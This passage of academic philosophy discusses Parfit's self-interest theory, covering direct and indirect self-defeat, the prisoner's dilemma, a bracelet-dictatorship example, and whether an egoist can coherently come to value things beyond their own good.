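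One reason to agree with the paper is that it seems unfair to criticise people for failing to do the impossible. Parfit answers a similar complaint in his essay on Gauthier. A man who can't bring himself to hand over the coconut could still have done so in the relevant sense, because only his own dispositions stopped him. Kate could put down her pen in the same sense. If being stopped by one's dispositions were an excuse, and if all our actions have causes, nobody would ever act irrationally.

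This reply works better for S's claim about what people have most reason to do than for its claim about what is irrational. The objection doesn't affect the first claim, since Kate would still be better off resting tonight and would still be worse off without her love of writing. But S also implies that Kate is irrational whenever she works through the night, which seems harsh because she has the best set of motives available to her. A defender of S could say that the criticism applies to what she does and not to her, or could give up the claim about irrationality. Either way, Kate's dilemma doesn't make her interests a less definite aim.

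Fullhart defends theories that are directly self-defeating, as S is in the prisoner's dilemma. Critics may say that such theories are inconsistent, because they imply that Olga and Sam each ought to defect but that together they ought not to both defect. He replies that these judgements are about different choices. We treat Sam's behaviour as part of Olga's circumstances when we ask what she should do, but not when we ask what they should do together. Only the answer to the first question can guide Olga, since she can't choose for both of them.

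He illustrates this with a dictatorship that uses electric-shock bracelets to control 100,000 people. One afternoon the bracelets stop working for a few minutes. The people could overthrow the government if they all took their bracelets off at once, but there is no time to talk, and anyone who removes a bracelet while others keep theirs on will face years of torture and then execution. It would be best if everyone removed their bracelet, but someone is almost certain to lose their nerve, so each person should leave theirs on.

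This seems right for S, which is a theory about what one person should do. Parfit held that failing collectively was a serious fault in a *moral* theory, because morality is supposed to answer the question of how we should all act. Self-defeat also isn't peculiar to self-interest. In *On the Nature and Structure of Self‐Interest, Morality and Practical Reasoning*, Temkin (2016) argues against Parfit that even theories that give everyone the same aims may be seriously self-defeating, depending on what the good is like.

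The Present-aim Theory can fail in this way for a single person. In Fullhart's version of the Russian nobleman story, the nobleman is a left-winger at 20 and a right-winger at 60, and at each age he can give $50,000 to the side he then supports. If he follows his present aims both times, the two gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would rather have made neither. S gives him a reason to avoid this, since it requires him to consider his whole life. But his 20-year-old and 60-year-old selves are in much the same position as Olga and Sam, so a supporter of full relativity will ask why he has to cooperate with himself and not with other people.

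Fullhart's defence does not cover indirect self-defeat. He notes that philosophers usually respond to it by distinguishing a standard for judging actions from a method of deciding what to do. A tennis player who keeps thinking about the score may play worse than one who thinks about the ball, but the score still determines who wins. But he allows that some forms of indirect self-defeat may be a reason to reject a theory.

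### What the agent wants afterwards

The distinction between a standard and a method protects S, but it doesn't settle what an agent's goal is once following S has led the agent to care about something else. The tennis player still wants to win while she watches the ball. But Kate wants her books to be good, and she will sacrifice some of her happiness for them. Like the widower who came to want to win at bridge, she now has a second terminal goal.

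An egoist might try to pursue self-interest without often thinking about it. Peter Railton described a consequentialist who rarely thinks about producing the best consequences, but who would change his ways if his life stopped meeting that standard. Similarly, a woman might love her husband without calculating what she gets out of it, yet be ready to leave if the marriage became bad for her on the whole. We could test Kate by offering her a pill that would replace her love of writing with an equally strong love of accountancy and make her slightly happier. Her other concerns are still subject to her own good if she would take the pill, but not if she would refuse it because of the books.

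Whether an agent can keep this background check and still get the benefits depends on where the benefits come from. Kate could probably lose herself in her work most of the time and still ask once a year whether writing was good for her. Friends might put up with someone who would leave a friendship that was ruining her life, but not with someone who would leave for a slightly better friend. The stranded driver can't keep the check at all, because if he would reconsider his promise when he got home, he would decide not to pay, and the stranger can see this in his face.

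An egoist has reason to become less selfish, but only up to a point. Hooker concludes that most people benefit from caring about a fairly small number of others, but he is not convinced that they benefit from benevolence towards everyone. He also thinks that people would probably be better off if their moral dispositions didn't always override their other motives.

None of this makes the original goal contradictory. An egoist can consistently give it up if he expects to gain, though he may not need to if he can get the same benefit another way. The driver could leave his watch with the stranger as security, for example, and remain as selfish as before. But if he has nothing to leave, he will get home only by becoming someone who would pay, at a cost to himself, without being forced to, and then his own interests are no longer his only ultimate goal.
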